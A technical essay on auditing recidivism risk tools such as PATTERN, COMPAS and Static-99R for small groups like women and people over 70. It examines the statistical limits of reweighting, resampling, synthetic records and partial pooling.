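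The values for individual ages at the upper end are too uncertain to confirm that rise. People aged 56 to 68 were 6% of the sample, or about 146 for each year of age. If 15% of the people at one of those ages had a new arrest, the 95% interval for an AUC of 0.68 at that age would run from 0.55 to 0.81. Analyzing each year of age separately avoids the arbitrary boundaries of wide age bands, but it divides the sample of 31,527 into fifty small groups.

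When Silver and colleagues regrouped their sample into Monahan's three age bands, they did find differential prediction. They took this as a sign that wide bands can exaggerate differences. Their main model may also have missed a curved pattern that three bands can pick up, because it only allows the effect of a point to change in a straight line with age.

Some differences between the studies remain. The PSA data include only defendants whom the courts released before their cases ended, and 23% of bookings did not lead to release. If judges detained the riskiest people more readily at some ages than at others, the pattern among those released could differ from the pattern among everyone scored.

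The pattern may also vary between places. In the smallest of the three counties, with 3,002 people, age did not predict any of the outcomes. Low statistical power is an unlikely explanation, because a sample of that size would have had roughly a 90% chance of detecting an effect on new arrests as strong as the one in the whole sample.

### What this means for people over 70

Neither study measures the risk of people over 70. The PSA sample stops at 68, and the PCRA study puts everyone aged 41 or older in one group. The data cannot test an extension of the PSA trend to people over 70, and 82% of the people it is based on were 45 or younger. Such an extension would give an estimated 14% risk for a 75-year-old whose score and case would imply 23% at age 34.

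The studies make it reasonable to expect that a tool that stops adjusting for age at 23 or 41 will overestimate risk at 75. That doesn't apply directly to COMPAS, because its raw scores keep falling with age until about 70, according to the reconstruction by Rudin and colleagues.

### A prison tool with separate scales for women

The First Step Act, a 2018 US law, required the Justice Department to introduce a risk tool for federal prisoners and review it every year. The tool is called PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism*, consultants found errors in the measures used to build an early version, and the current version, 1.3, followed. It has 15 items and four scales, which cover general and violent reoffending separately for men and women. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *First Step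 Act Earned Time Credits* explains that the scales differ because risk factors vary between men and women.

A prisoner's rating affects how soon they can leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of programmes, and those who stay at "minimum" or "low" risk on both scales can earn 15.

The newest official review of PATTERN is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), which GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, still described as the latest in *Federal Prisons* (January 2026). Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025), in *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, also tested the tool's predictive strength and its neutrality between racial and ethnic groups.

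The official review covers 35,136 men and 5,157 women who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. PATTERN was not yet in use, so the reviewers calculated each person's score from prison records. They counted any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years as general reoffending, leaving out most traffic offences.

| Risk level | Men: general | Women: general | Men: violent | Women: violent |
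|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 10% | 7% | 2% | 2% |
| Low | 31% | 34% | 10% | 7% |
| Medium | 59% | 56% | 21% | 17% |
| High | 78% | 70% | 39% | 21% |

On the general scales, women and men with the same risk label reoffended at nearly the same rate, except in the top category, where women reoffended 8 points less often. This is a large improvement on the PCRA, which had a 15-point gap at moderate risk. It suggests that designers can remove much of the overestimate for women by building and scoring a separate scale for them.

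But separate scales don't guarantee this. Of the women rated high risk for violence, 21% had a new violent arrest, compared with 39% of the men. Only 56 women were rated high risk, so the 95% interval for their rate is wide (13% to 34%), but all of it lies below the men's 39%. The designers choose the cutoffs for each scale, so "high" on one scale need not mean the same as on another.

PATTERN also gives age far more weight than the PCRA or the PSA do. On the men's general scale, being under 26 adds 35 points and being over 60 adds none. A man with 20 points from the other items would be rated "low" if he were over 60 and "high" if he were under 26.

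We don't know whether that is the right amount, because the review reports no reoffending rates by age. The data would allow at least a partial check. The sample includes about 1,790 men and 206 women over 60. If about 10% of them reoffended, comparing that rate with the one PATTERN implies would have an 80% chance of detecting an error of 2 percentage points for the men and 6 for the women. The test would be weaker for people over 70. It would also miss many people who had served very long sentences, because the reviewers dropped 2,424 people who lacked the records needed to calculate a score. Most of them had entered prison before September 2006, so they were probably older than average.

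### Small groups among 40,000 people

The review covers 5,157 women, almost four times as many as the Broward file, so its estimates for women as a whole are more precise. PATTERN's general scale for women has an AUC of 0.776, with a 95% interval from 0.763 to 0.789. But the review also compares five racial and ethnic groups, some of which contain few women. The last column below gives each group's average difference in reoffending, in percentage points, from white women with the same general score. A negative figure means that PATTERN overestimates the group's risk relative to white women.

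| Women | Total | Rated medium or high | Of these, reoffended (95% interval) | Difference at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,112 | 415 | 63% (58% to 67%) | |
| Hispanic | 1,464 | 221 | 57% (51% to 64%) | −4 |
| Black | 1,237 | 259 | 54% (48% to 60%) | −8 |
| Native American | 248 | 61 | 80% (69% to 88%) | +11 |
| Asian | 96 | 11 | 91% (62% to 98%) | −10 |

The overestimates for Black and Hispanic women are statistically significant. So is the underestimate for Native American women, which shows that a sample of 248 people can be enough to detect a large error. Among the 187 Native American women whom PATTERN rated minimum or low, 47% reoffended, compared with 27% of white women with those ratings.

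For Asian women, the high positive predictive value suggests that PATTERN underestimates their risk, while the comparison at the same score suggests that it overestimates it. The predictive value comes from 11 women, while the comparison uses all 96, of whom 16 reoffended, but its p-value of 0.058 implies a 95% interval from about −20 points to just above zero. The review estimates an almost identical difference for Asian men, −9 points, which is highly significant because the sample includes 582 of them.

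The review's summary nonetheless lists Asian women among the groups whose risk PATTERN overestimates, alongside groups for which the evidence is much stronger. GAO repeats the 10% figure without an interval. Readers of either document would have no reason to suspect that the estimate for Asian women is far less certain than the one for Black women.

Comparisons between years are also uncertain. The National Institute of Justice describes the overestimate for Black women as worsening, because it grew from 6.9 points among people released in 2018 to 7.9 points among those released in 2019. That 1-point rise could easily be due to chance, because with this many Black and white women, each estimate has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points and the change between them has a standard error of about 2 points.

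Violent reoffending is even harder to study, because only 285 women had a new violent arrest. The reviewers mark a result as less certain when any of its four cells (rated higher or lower risk, reoffended or not) contains fewer than 30 people. On the women's violence scale, that applies to every group except Black women. Even among the 2,112 white women, only 12 were rated medium or high risk and then had a violent arrest.

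One of the 96 Asian women had a new violent arrest. The review gives an AUC of 0.716 for this group, with a 95% interval from 0.618 to 0.813. With a single reoffender, the AUC depends entirely on how her score ranks against the other 95 women's. The interval reflects uncertainty about those 95 but does not account for the chance that a different woman could have reoffended. One that did would cover most of the possible range. The reviewers advise caution about this result, but the printed interval looks narrower than the one for Native American women, 28 of whom had a violent arrest.

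Dividing the women by age as well as race leaves almost nothing to analyse. Based on the review's percentages, the sample includes about 38 Black, 35 Hispanic, 9 Asian and 6 Native American women over 60, and one Asian woman under 26.

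## What can reweighting or resampling the existing records fix?

An auditor who can't get more records can still change how much each existing record counts. The usual tool is the importance weight, which Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, define as a ratio:

weight = *q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*).

Here *p*(*x*) is how common people with features *x* are in the data, and *q*(*x*) is how common they are in the population the auditor wants to describe. Fitting a weighted model means minimising the sum, over all records, of each record's error times its weight.

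If a record has a weight of 3, the model's error on it counts three times. Adding two more copies of the record has the same effect, so both lead to the same best-fitting model. Oversampling usually picks the records to copy at random, so it matches weighting only on average. Undersampling deletes random records from the larger group. Auditors can also add synthetic records, which a program generates from real ones. The best-known method, SMOTE, places each new record at a random point between two similar real records.

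### When the file has the wrong mix

Women are 19% of the Broward file but 27% of people arrested nationally. To match the national mix, an auditor would weight each woman by 0.27/0.19, or 1.42, and each man by 0.90. The overall reoffending rate would fall from 45.1% to 44.2%.

Weighting corrects the overall rate well if the women in the file resemble the women they represent. But the rate for women stays at 35.7% because every woman has the same weight, so the correction doesn't improve an audit that reports each group separately.

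Reweighting also can't add kinds of people who are missing from the file. Because of ProPublica's follow-up error, the two-year file includes only reoffenders among people scored after 1 April 2014. Their reoffending rate is 100% whatever weights they get, so the only sensible weight for them is zero.

### When one model has to serve two groups

Weights can also change how a model treats a minority whose pattern differs from the majority's. In the earlier invented example of 810 men and 190 women, a model that used only prior arrests underestimated men's risk by about 2 points and overestimated women's by about 8. The auditor could make both sexes count equally by giving each woman a weight of 4.3.

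| Prior arrests | Men's rate | Women's rate | Unweighted prediction | Weighted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 35% | 25% | 33% | 30% |
| Many | 65% | 55% | 63% | 61% |

The predictions are now about 5 points too low for men and 5 points too high for women. The auditor has moved error from women to men, which may be fairer, but most people in the file now get a worse prediction. Letting the model use sex as well as prior arrests would be better here, because it could then fit all four rates exactly, whatever the weights.

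### Thirty-five people counted 22 times

Neither reweighting nor resampling helps much when a group has too few cases. Suppose an auditor wants the 35 people over 70 in a file of 6,900 to count as 10% of the total. Each needs a weight of about 22, so together they count as 763 people alongside the 6,865 others.

The cost shows up in the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision:

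effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the whole file, this is 7,628² / (35 × 21.8² + 6,865), or about 2,500. The formula assumes that outcomes vary about as much in every group, so it is only a guide. The table applies it to three groups.

| Group | People | Target share | Weight per person | Effective size of the whole file | Effective size of the group |
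|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,300 | 50% | 4.3 | 4,200 | 1,300 |
| Aged 18 to 20 | 200 | 10% | 3.7 | 5,900 | 200 |
| Over 70 | 35 | 10% | 22 | 2,500 | 35 |

The last column never changes, because everyone within a group has the same weight. Undersampling is even more wasteful. To make the over-70s 10% of the file, the auditor would have to delete all but 315 of the younger people's records, leaving 350 in total.

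Duplication can also make estimates look more precise than they are, because most software counts rows rather than people. If 4 of the 35 reoffended, the 95% interval for their underlying rate runs from 4.5% to 26%, but a program given 763 rows copied from their records would report roughly 9% to 14%. Copies can also defeat safeguards against overfitting. A decision tree may require at least 20 records in each final group, and one older man copied 22 times meets that requirement alone.

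### Balancing the outcomes

Much of the research on resampling concerns rare outcomes rather than rare groups. Analysts often balance a dataset so that half of the records show the outcome, because otherwise a model can score well by predicting that the outcome never happens.

Balancing distorts the predicted risks. If a share *p* of people have the outcome, balancing multiplies everyone's predicted odds by roughly (1 − *p*)/*p*. For general reoffending in the Broward file, the factor is only 1.2. In ProPublica's sample for violent reoffending, 652 of 4,020 people had a new violent offence, so the factor is 5.2. A person with a 10% risk would then get a prediction of about 36%.

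Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested this with logistic regression in 24 simulated settings. They varied the share of people with the outcome (30%, 10% or 1%), the number of predictors and the size of the training set, and ran each setting 2,000 times. Oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE all produced risk estimates that were far too high. When 10% of people had the outcome, the typical error was at least 2.1 units of log-odds, close to the 2.2 that the formula implies. None of the methods improved the median AUC in any setting.

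They also predicted ovarian cancer in 3,369 patients, 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. With the usual 50% cutoff, models trained on the original data detected only about 30% of the cancers. Balancing the data raised this to around 70%. Lowering the original models' cutoff to 19% achieved the same and kept the predicted risks accurate.

Later studies mostly agree, and extend the result beyond logistic regression. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them. One is *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026), which covers ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients. In that study, resampling consistently worsened calibration and did not systematically improve ranking. In their own benchmark, Intharah and colleagues found that SMOTE made no significant difference to the AUC of random forests or gradient boosting,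 another method that combines many trees. It made a newer kind of model, pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables, slightly worse.

Balancing can still help weaker models. The same survey describes a benchmark of 104 datasets in which SMOTE raised the average AUC of decision trees from 0.81 to 0.88. The damage to calibration also depends on the method. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) found that SMOTE added only about 0.01 to the calibration error of tree-based models across five datasets, while undersampling raised that error from 0.008 to 0.395 on the most unbalanced dataset.

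The evidence is mixed on whether recalibration can undo the damage. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues removed most of the average error by re-estimating only the model's intercept on the original data. Liu also found recalibration effective, but in simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Intharah and colleagues, it did not always work. Recalibrating on the whole file also doesn't guarantee correct risks for a scarce group such as the over-70s, and recalibrating on that group alone relies on perhaps four reoffenders.

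### Weights that erase real differences

A popular fairness method, proposed by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, chooses weights that make group and outcome unrelated in the training data. The weight for each combination is

weight = (group's share × outcome's share) / (share of records with both).

In the larger Broward file, the weights for women and men would be as follows.

| | Reoffended | Weight | Did not reoffend | Weight |
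|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 498 | 1.26 | 897 | 0.85 |
| Men | 2,753 | 0.95 | 3,066 | 1.04 |

After weighting, both sexes have a reoffending rate of 45%. A model that used sex would therefore overestimate women's average risk by about 9 points. Auditors already find an error in the same direction in COMPAS scores. The four reoffenders over 70 would each get a weight of 3.9, which would raise the reoffending rate for that age group from 11% to 45%.

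For a group with a higher rate of the outcome, such as teenagers, the method lowers the predicted risk. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated this case with 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people. The smaller group made up 20% of each dataset, and 13.5% of its members had the outcome, compared with 10% of everyone else. The weights narrowed the gap in false negative rates, but about three quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in the smaller group, whose false negative rate rose by 6 points. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed these additional missed cases. The simulated outcomes were accurate by design, but if the recorded difference between two groups came from biased records, removing it could improve the predictions.

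Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) make that argument about COMPAS in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, on the grounds that arrests reflect policing as well as offending. They trained a model on COMPAS risk ratings, then repeatedly relabelled and reweighted the records until Black and other defendants were rated high risk at nearly the same rate. The model's accuracy in reproducing the ratings fell by 31% for Black defendants and 5% for everyone else.

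They also compared the predictions with two-year outcomes. Among Black defendants, one kind of error fell from 63 cases to 2, while the other rose from 107 to 250. This suggests the adjusted model gave almost everyone the same rating, which satisfies the constraint but makes it useless for telling people apart. Arrest records may well misstate who offends, but the file has no other measure of offending, so this experiment can't show that the adjusted model predicts offending more accurately.

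The experiment concerned race, so its figures don't apply to age or sex. Other balancing experiments on these data can miss the damage to predicted risks. *Improving Fairness of AI Systems with Lossless De-biasing* (2021), for example, oversampled chosen combinations of group and outcome in the COMPAS data. It reported balanced accuracy and five fairness metrics, none of which measures calibration.

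### Flexible models that ignore the weights

Weights change which errors a model makes, so they have little effect if the model makes no errors on its training data. Byrd and Lipton tested this with neural networks trained to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, using 5,000 of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other.

The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images that the networks classified as dogs was not clearly related to the weights. A language model trained to recognise paraphrases gave a similar result. Penalising large values inside the network restored some of the effect, but the size of the effect then depended on the strength of the penalty, which has no obvious connection to the weights an auditor wants.

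Removing images of one class made the networks favour the other class, and weighting the remaining images more heavily did not correct this.

Xu, Ye and Ruan later explained mathematically why the effect fades in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that weights can still matter when training stops after a limited number of steps.

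Most models of court data are less prone to this problem because many defendants share the same age, sex, charge level and number of priors but have different outcomes, so no model can use those features to predict every outcome correctly. Weights therefore keep their effect in a logistic regression or a small tree. They may lose it in a large network, or in a tree that keeps splitting, if the file has enough detail to distinguish every defendant.

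### A proof that a constraint can recover lost information

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that, under certain conditions, an auditor can recover the best possible yes-or-no classifier even when a disadvantaged group's positive cases (people with the outcome being predicted) are missing from the training data more often than its negative cases. The auditor does this by requiring equal true positive rates for the disadvantaged and advantaged groups, a constraint known as equal opportunity.

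Suppose the disadvantaged group includes 450 people who look likely to be positive, of whom 300 are positive and 150 are negative. If two thirds of the positive cases are lost, 100 positive and 150 negative cases remain. An ordinary model will predict "negative" for all of them, and its true positive rate for the group will fall to zero. Under the constraint, a model that did this would have to do the same to the larger group, whose records are intact, which would cause many more errors. The model makes fewer errors by classifying both groups correctly.

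If *r* is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, *η* is the error rate of the best classifier and *β* is the share of positive cases that survive, recovery requires

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*((1 − *η*)*β* − *η*) > 0.

This condition holds whenever *r* is below one half and *η* is below one third. It is easier to satisfy when *r* is small, because the larger group then dominates the fit. For a group that makes up 0.5% of the population, almost any error rate below 50% satisfies it.

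That seems encouraging for the over-70s until one looks at the other conditions.

| The proof assumes | In the Broward data |
|---|---|
| Both groups have the same underlying rate of positive cases | 36% of women and 47% of men reoffended |
| The best classifier is wrong equally often in both groups | If 11% of the over-70s reoffend, predicting "no" for all of them is wrong 11% of the time, far less often than models are for the whole file |
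| The larger group's records are undistorted | ProPublica's follow-up and matching errors affect everyone |
| Cases go missing at random within the disadvantaged group | Judges decide who is released, so missing outcomes probably depend on apparent risk |
| The number of records is unlimited | The over-70s may include four reoffenders |

For women, the first condition is the most serious. Blum and Stangl also show that reweighting works when positive cases are missing or mislabelled, though it can fail when both happen at once. But they estimate how many cases are missing by assuming equal rates across groups. Applied to the Broward file, this method would treat a real difference between the sexes as missing data. It would imply that 38% of women's rearrests had disappeared and give each recorded one a weight of 1.6.

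The last condition rules out the over-70s. With only four reoffenders, their true positive rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so a constraint based on it would mostly reflect chance. The proof also uses "under-representation" to mean that one kind of outcome is missing, whereas the over-70s are scarce mainly because police arrest few of them.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to any distribution of data and any class of models, provided that the best classifier already satisfies the constraint and is robust. *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification* (Diana and Tolbert, 2023) allows groups to have different rates and to overlap. But its method needs a small unbiased sample to estimate how many positive cases are missing from each group, and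 it assumes that memberships such as sex and age group are independent. If 11% of people over 70 reoffend, an unbiased sample would need about 100 of them to include 11 reoffenders.

### What synthetic defendants contain

SMOTE makes a new record from two real ones with the formula

new record = first record + *λ* × (second record − first record),

where *λ* is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose one reoffender is 72 with no priors and another is 78 with six. With *λ* = 0.5, the method adds a 75-year-old reoffender with three priors. Nobody has observed such a person, and the label "reoffended" is an assumption.

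Four reoffenders over 70 form only six pairs, so every synthetic reoffender would lie on one of six lines. If a matching error gave one of the four somebody else's criminal record, three of those lines would connect to the faulty record. Research that Intharah and colleagues review shows that SMOTE also places very few records near the edge of a group's range, which is where the oldest defendants are. Interpolated records also vary less than real ones. If SMOTE paired people at random, the variance of each feature would be a third lower in the synthetic records than in the real ones.

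Programs based on language models can draw on more than the original cases. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, studied four open models, using COMPAS among other datasets. They describe the output as roughly a mixture:

synthetic data ≈ (1 − *α*) × the model's prior + *α* × the pattern in the examples.

The prior is what the model generates from the instructions alone, and *α* reflects how strongly the examples influence it. When the researchers increased a racial group's share of the example rows, its share of the synthetic data rose almost linearly. Eighty examples had more influence than 20. The models also copied relationships between variables. In tests with census income data, raising the share of high earners among the women in the examples raised it among the synthetic women but hardly changed it among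 the synthetic men.

If an auditor gave such a model the 35 over-70s and asked for a thousand more, any chance pattern in the 35 could spread through the thousand. The rest of what the new records showed would come from what the model had learned about old age and crime. Some of that may be correct, since arrests become rarer with age. But the auditor couldn't tell how much of the resulting rate came from defendants and how much from the model's training text. That text could even include ProPublica's file, which has been public for a decade. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) similarly describes GReaT, a language model fine-tuned on table rows, as bringing in general knowledge along with an opaque picture of subgroups that depends on the prompt.

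The synthetic records may also lack variety. *Large Language Models for Imbalanced Classification* (2025) reports that earlier language-model methods failed to produce diverse records for small classes, and proposes a method meant to fix this. More varied records still wouldn't show how real people behave.

Synthetic records can still be useful for training. In one set of hiring simulations, *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) reports the same average accuracy, 63.1%, whether the added minority applicants were real or synthetic. Neither kind improved on the 63.3% accuracy from the original data. The comparison was possible because the researchers had real applicants to test on.

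An auditor can't use synthetic records to test whether COMPAS overestimates the risk of people over 70. The test needs records of real people that age, with the scores the county gave them and whether they were later arrested. A generator makes up both the score and the outcome, so the test would compare one assumption with another. A thousand synthetic records would only give a narrow confidence interval around the arrest rate the generator assumed.

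Researchers often make similar mistakes without intending to test on synthetic people. Intharah and colleagues drew a random sample of studies that applied resampling to a practical problem and coded 110 of them from the full text. In 46, the researchers had resampled the whole dataset before dividing it into training and test sets. A copy of a test case, or a blend of it with another record, can then end up in the training data and make the model look more accurate than it is. The survey also describes more than 20 studies of preterm birth whose near-perfect results got much worse when other researchers divided the data before resampling.

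An auditor can properly use invented defendants in two ways without knowing how often real people over 70 reoffend. One is to score pairs who differ only in age. The other is to simulate data with a known error of 10 points for the over-70s and count how often the planned test detects it.

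## What can be borrowed from other groups and places?

Reweighting adds no information about the 35 people over 70. Records of other people might add some, if the auditor can say how those people resemble the over-70s. The estimate then depends partly on this assumed resemblance, and most heavily when the group is small.

### A compromise between two rates

Partial pooling estimates a small group's rate as a weighted average of its own rate and a wider pattern:

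estimate = (*n* × own rate + *k* × wider rate) / (*n* + *k*).

Here *n* is the number of people in the group, and *k* is the weight given to the wider pattern, measured in people. Suppose 4 of the 35 over-70s reoffended (11%), and the wider pattern, perhaps the rate for people in their sixties, is 20%. If the auditor sets *k* to 50, the estimate is (4 + 0.20 × 50) / (35 + 50), or about 16%.

The choice of *k* depends on how much we expect similar groups to differ. If their underlying rates typically differ from the wider rate *p* by *d*, the matching weight *k* is roughly *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

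| Weight of the wider pattern | Typical distance it implies | Estimate for the over-70s |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 11% |
| 10 people | 13 points | 13% |
| 50 people | 6 points | 16% |
| 200 people | 3 points | 19% |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 20% |

An auditor with dozens of comparable groups can estimate *d* from the data, a method called empirical Bayes. Three or four age bands are too few for that, so the auditor has to choose the weight largely by judgement and should show the results for several weights.

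Pooling reduces variance but can add bias. With a weight of 50, it cuts the sampling error of the estimate by almost 60%, but it also moves the estimate 59% of the way to the wider pattern's 20%, whether or not the underlying rate for the over-70s is near 20%. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, for different underlying rates.

| Underlying rate for the over-70s | Using their own rate | Pooling with a weight of 50 |
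|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7 | 9.0 |
| 11% | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 15% | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 6.8 | 2.8 |

Pooling helps a lot if the over-70s resemble neighbouring age groups and does serious damage if they are much less risky, but thirty-five records are too few to tell which is true.

Pooling can also change whether a finding is statistically significant. Relative to white prisoners of the same sex, PATTERN overestimated risk by 10 points for Asian women, just short of significance, and by 9 points for the much larger group of Asian men. If an auditor judged that the true figure for women typically lies within about 4 points of the men's estimate, the pooled estimate for women would be about 9 points, with an interval from 3 to 16. The result for women would then be significant, but almost two thirds of the weight in the estimate would come from the men's data.

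### Pooling accuracy figures

The same arithmetic can estimate a model's accuracy for each group. In the simplest Bayesian version, the auditor adds two imaginary people to each group, one predicted correctly and one incorrectly. If the model is right about *c* of *n* real people, its estimated accuracy is (*c* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is partial pooling with a weight of 2 and a wider rate of 50%.

Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, compared this with a method that also uses people who have scores but no recorded outcomes:

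- From the people with outcomes, estimate a curve for each group that converts the model's scores into actual chances of reoffending.
- Assume that the groups' curves vary around a common curve, so that a group with few outcomes stays close to it.
- Apply each curve to the people without outcomes, and calculate how often the model is probably right about them.

They tested it on models they had trained on the COMPAS data. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, in their estimates of a neural network's performance gap between women and men. They treated the gap in the full test set as the true value.

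| Method | Accuracy gap, 10 known outcomes | True positive rate gap, 200 known outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 33.7 | 10.0 |
| Two imaginary people per group | 21.6 | 9.5 |
| Shared curves and people without outcomes | 5.0 | 1.9 |

The improvement is large, but the test conditions were favourable because Ji and colleagues hid outcomes at random, and outcomes in court data are seldom missing at random. For example, about 3,100 people with COMPAS scores are missing from ProPublica's two-year file, and nearly all of them had no new arrest. A curve fitted to the file would predict far too many reoffenders among them. The method's intervals also became too narrow as the number of known outcomes grew, probably because the assumed form of the curve was slightly wrong.

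Groups defined by two features at once offer another way to borrow. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, model a crossed group such as Black women as

log-odds for the group = effect of race + effect of sex + the group's own deviation.

The model assumes that the deviations are small unless the data show otherwise. Data on all Black defendants and all women therefore help to estimate the rate for Black women, but the estimate for a large enough group can still differ from the sum.

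Foulds and colleagues tested this on random samples containing 1% of the COMPAS data, or several dozen people. From these samples, they estimated the largest ratio between any two race-and-sex groups in the chance of a given rating, and compared it with the estimate from all the data. Estimates from raw rates were typically off by a factor of 1.7, and those from the model with deviations by a factor of 1.5. With so few people, a Bayesian model with no deviations did best, at 1.2. In census data, the model with deviations was the most accurate.

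Two other Bayesian models did worse than raw rates on the COMPAS samples, so a Bayesian method isn't necessarily safer. The researchers also merged Asian and Native American defendants into "other" before the experiment because there were so few of them. This pooled the smallest groups completely, so the experiment couldn't show whether partial pooling would have worked better for them.

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Bayesian model with a penalised regression. The regression includes an effect for each feature and one for each crossed group, and the penalty sets most of the unneeded effects to zero. Without a penalty every group keeps its own rate, and a very large penalty gives all groups the same rate. The method uses the penalty size that gives the best predictions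 for records left out of the fit.

One study used hospital records, not court data, to test a model that predicted which diabetes patients would soon return to hospital. When a sample of 5,000 patients was divided into 32 groups by race, age and sex, 8 of the groups had fewer than 10 people. Pooled estimates were much closer to the truth than raw rates, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Two older pooling formulas did about as well as the study's new one.

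The intervals improved far less, and were at most 20% narrower than the ordinary ones. An auditor would gain a 20% reduction by increasing a group from 35 people to 55. For false negative rates, the regression found no detectable differences between groups, which Herlihy and colleagues attributed to samples that were too small rather than to equal treatment by the model.

### Assuming that risk never rises with age

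An auditor can also borrow the shape of the relationship between age and offending. Offending generally declines after early adulthood, so the auditor might, for example, require that predicted risk never rise with age after 30.

A rule that reoffending rates cannot rise with age changes the estimates only when the observed rates do rise. Suppose 40 of 250 people in their sixties reoffended (16%), and 4 of 35 people over 70 (11%). The rate falls with age, so both estimates stay the same. If 8 of the over-70s had reoffended (23%), the usual fitting method would merge the two groups and give both a rate of 48/285, or 17%.

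The rule lowers the upper end of the range for the over-70s. On their own, the records of the 35 over-70s are consistent with an underlying rate of up to 26%. The interval for people in their sixties ends at 21%, so under the rule the over-70s' rate is unlikely to be higher than that. The lower end of their range stays at 4.5%, because the rule sets no limit on how fast risk falls with age.

However, the rule would hide a real exception. If the over-70s did reoffend at 23%, the fitted curve would show 17%, with no sign of a conflict. Publishing the curves fitted with and without the rule would reveal the discrepancy.

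For *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020), Wang, Han and colleagues built one of their models around a shape like this. They designed it to lower predicted risk in steps as people get older, and placed the steps at ages where another model's predictions dropped sharply. In their Kentucky data, however, the recorded reoffending rate peaked in the early to mid-thirties.

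Both patterns can be right because the model also counts prior arrests. Younger people usually have fewer of these, so risk can fall with age among people with the same record even while the overall rate rises. But a method that looks only for drops is poorly suited to detecting a rise. The final Kentucky model has no age step after 47, so it treats a 50-year-old and a 70-year-old with the same record alike.

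### How Static-99R borrowed from 24 samples

Static-99 is a widely used tool for estimating whether men convicted of sexual offences will commit another. One of its ten items originally added a point for men under 25, so a 26-year-old and a 76-year-old with the same history got the same score. Hanson (2005), in *The Validity of Static-99 with Older Sexual Offenders*, examined whether this scoring missed the decline in risk in old age.

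No single study had enough older men to set new points for them. *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* (Helmus and colleagues, 2012) combined 24 samples from eight countries, with 8,390 men in all, but its main analysis included only 459 men in their sixties and 139 aged 70 or over.

The researchers set aside 2,392 men with more than ten years of follow-up for testing, and used 5,714 others to choose the points. The points had to be whole numbers, with each point corresponding to about a third more risk. The researchers wanted the points to decline gradually with age, so they treated sudden changes between neighbouring age bands as chance. Two analysts worked separately and proposed slightly different points for men under 60, but both subtracted three points for men aged 60 or over.

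The revised tool, Static-99R, adds one point for men under 35, makes no change for men aged 35 to 39, and subtracts one point for men aged 40 to 59 and three for men aged 60 or over. Subtracting three points cuts the predicted risk by more than half. The table compares the predicted and actual numbers of men who committed a new sexual offence within five years.

| Men | Number | Reoffended | Static-99 predicted | Static-99R predicted |
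|---|---|---|---|---|
| In their sixties, all data | 313 | 9 | 27.5 | 13.4 |
| In their seventies, all data | 79 | 3 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| In their sixties, test data only | 114 | 5 | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| Aged 50 or over, test data only | 337 | 20 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

For men in their sixties, the original tool predicted three times as many reoffenders as there were. The revision reduced the ratio of predicted to actual reoffenders to 1.49, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 2.86. The interval is wide because it depends on only nine reoffenders, and the number of younger men in the 24 samples doesn't change that. The AUC in the test data rose only from 0.713 to 0.720 because few men were old enough for the change to affect them much, so an auditor who looked only at the AUC would have missed nearly all of the benefit.

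The predictions in each row of the table come from a formula refitted to that row's data, so the predicted total for all ages automatically matches the actual total. The test therefore shows that Static-99R spreads risk correctly across ages, but not that its published risk levels would hold in a new place.

Static-99R still overestimates violent reoffending after age 50, by a factor of 1.58. Helmus and colleagues chose the points for age to fit sexual offences, and violent offending declines faster with age than sexual offending does.

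Researchers disagree about what the age effect means. *What Does It Mean When Age Is Related to Recidivism* reports that age at first offence predicted reoffending best, and concludes that nobody should adjust a score that already includes age at first offence merely because a man is older. On this view, men released late in life are often lower-risk because they started offending late, and a man who has offended since his youth may not have become safer. Helmus and colleagues reply that a risk tool can use age even if nobody knows why age predicts reoffending. That is a fair defence of the average prediction, but it doesn't show that the three points suit every kind of older man.

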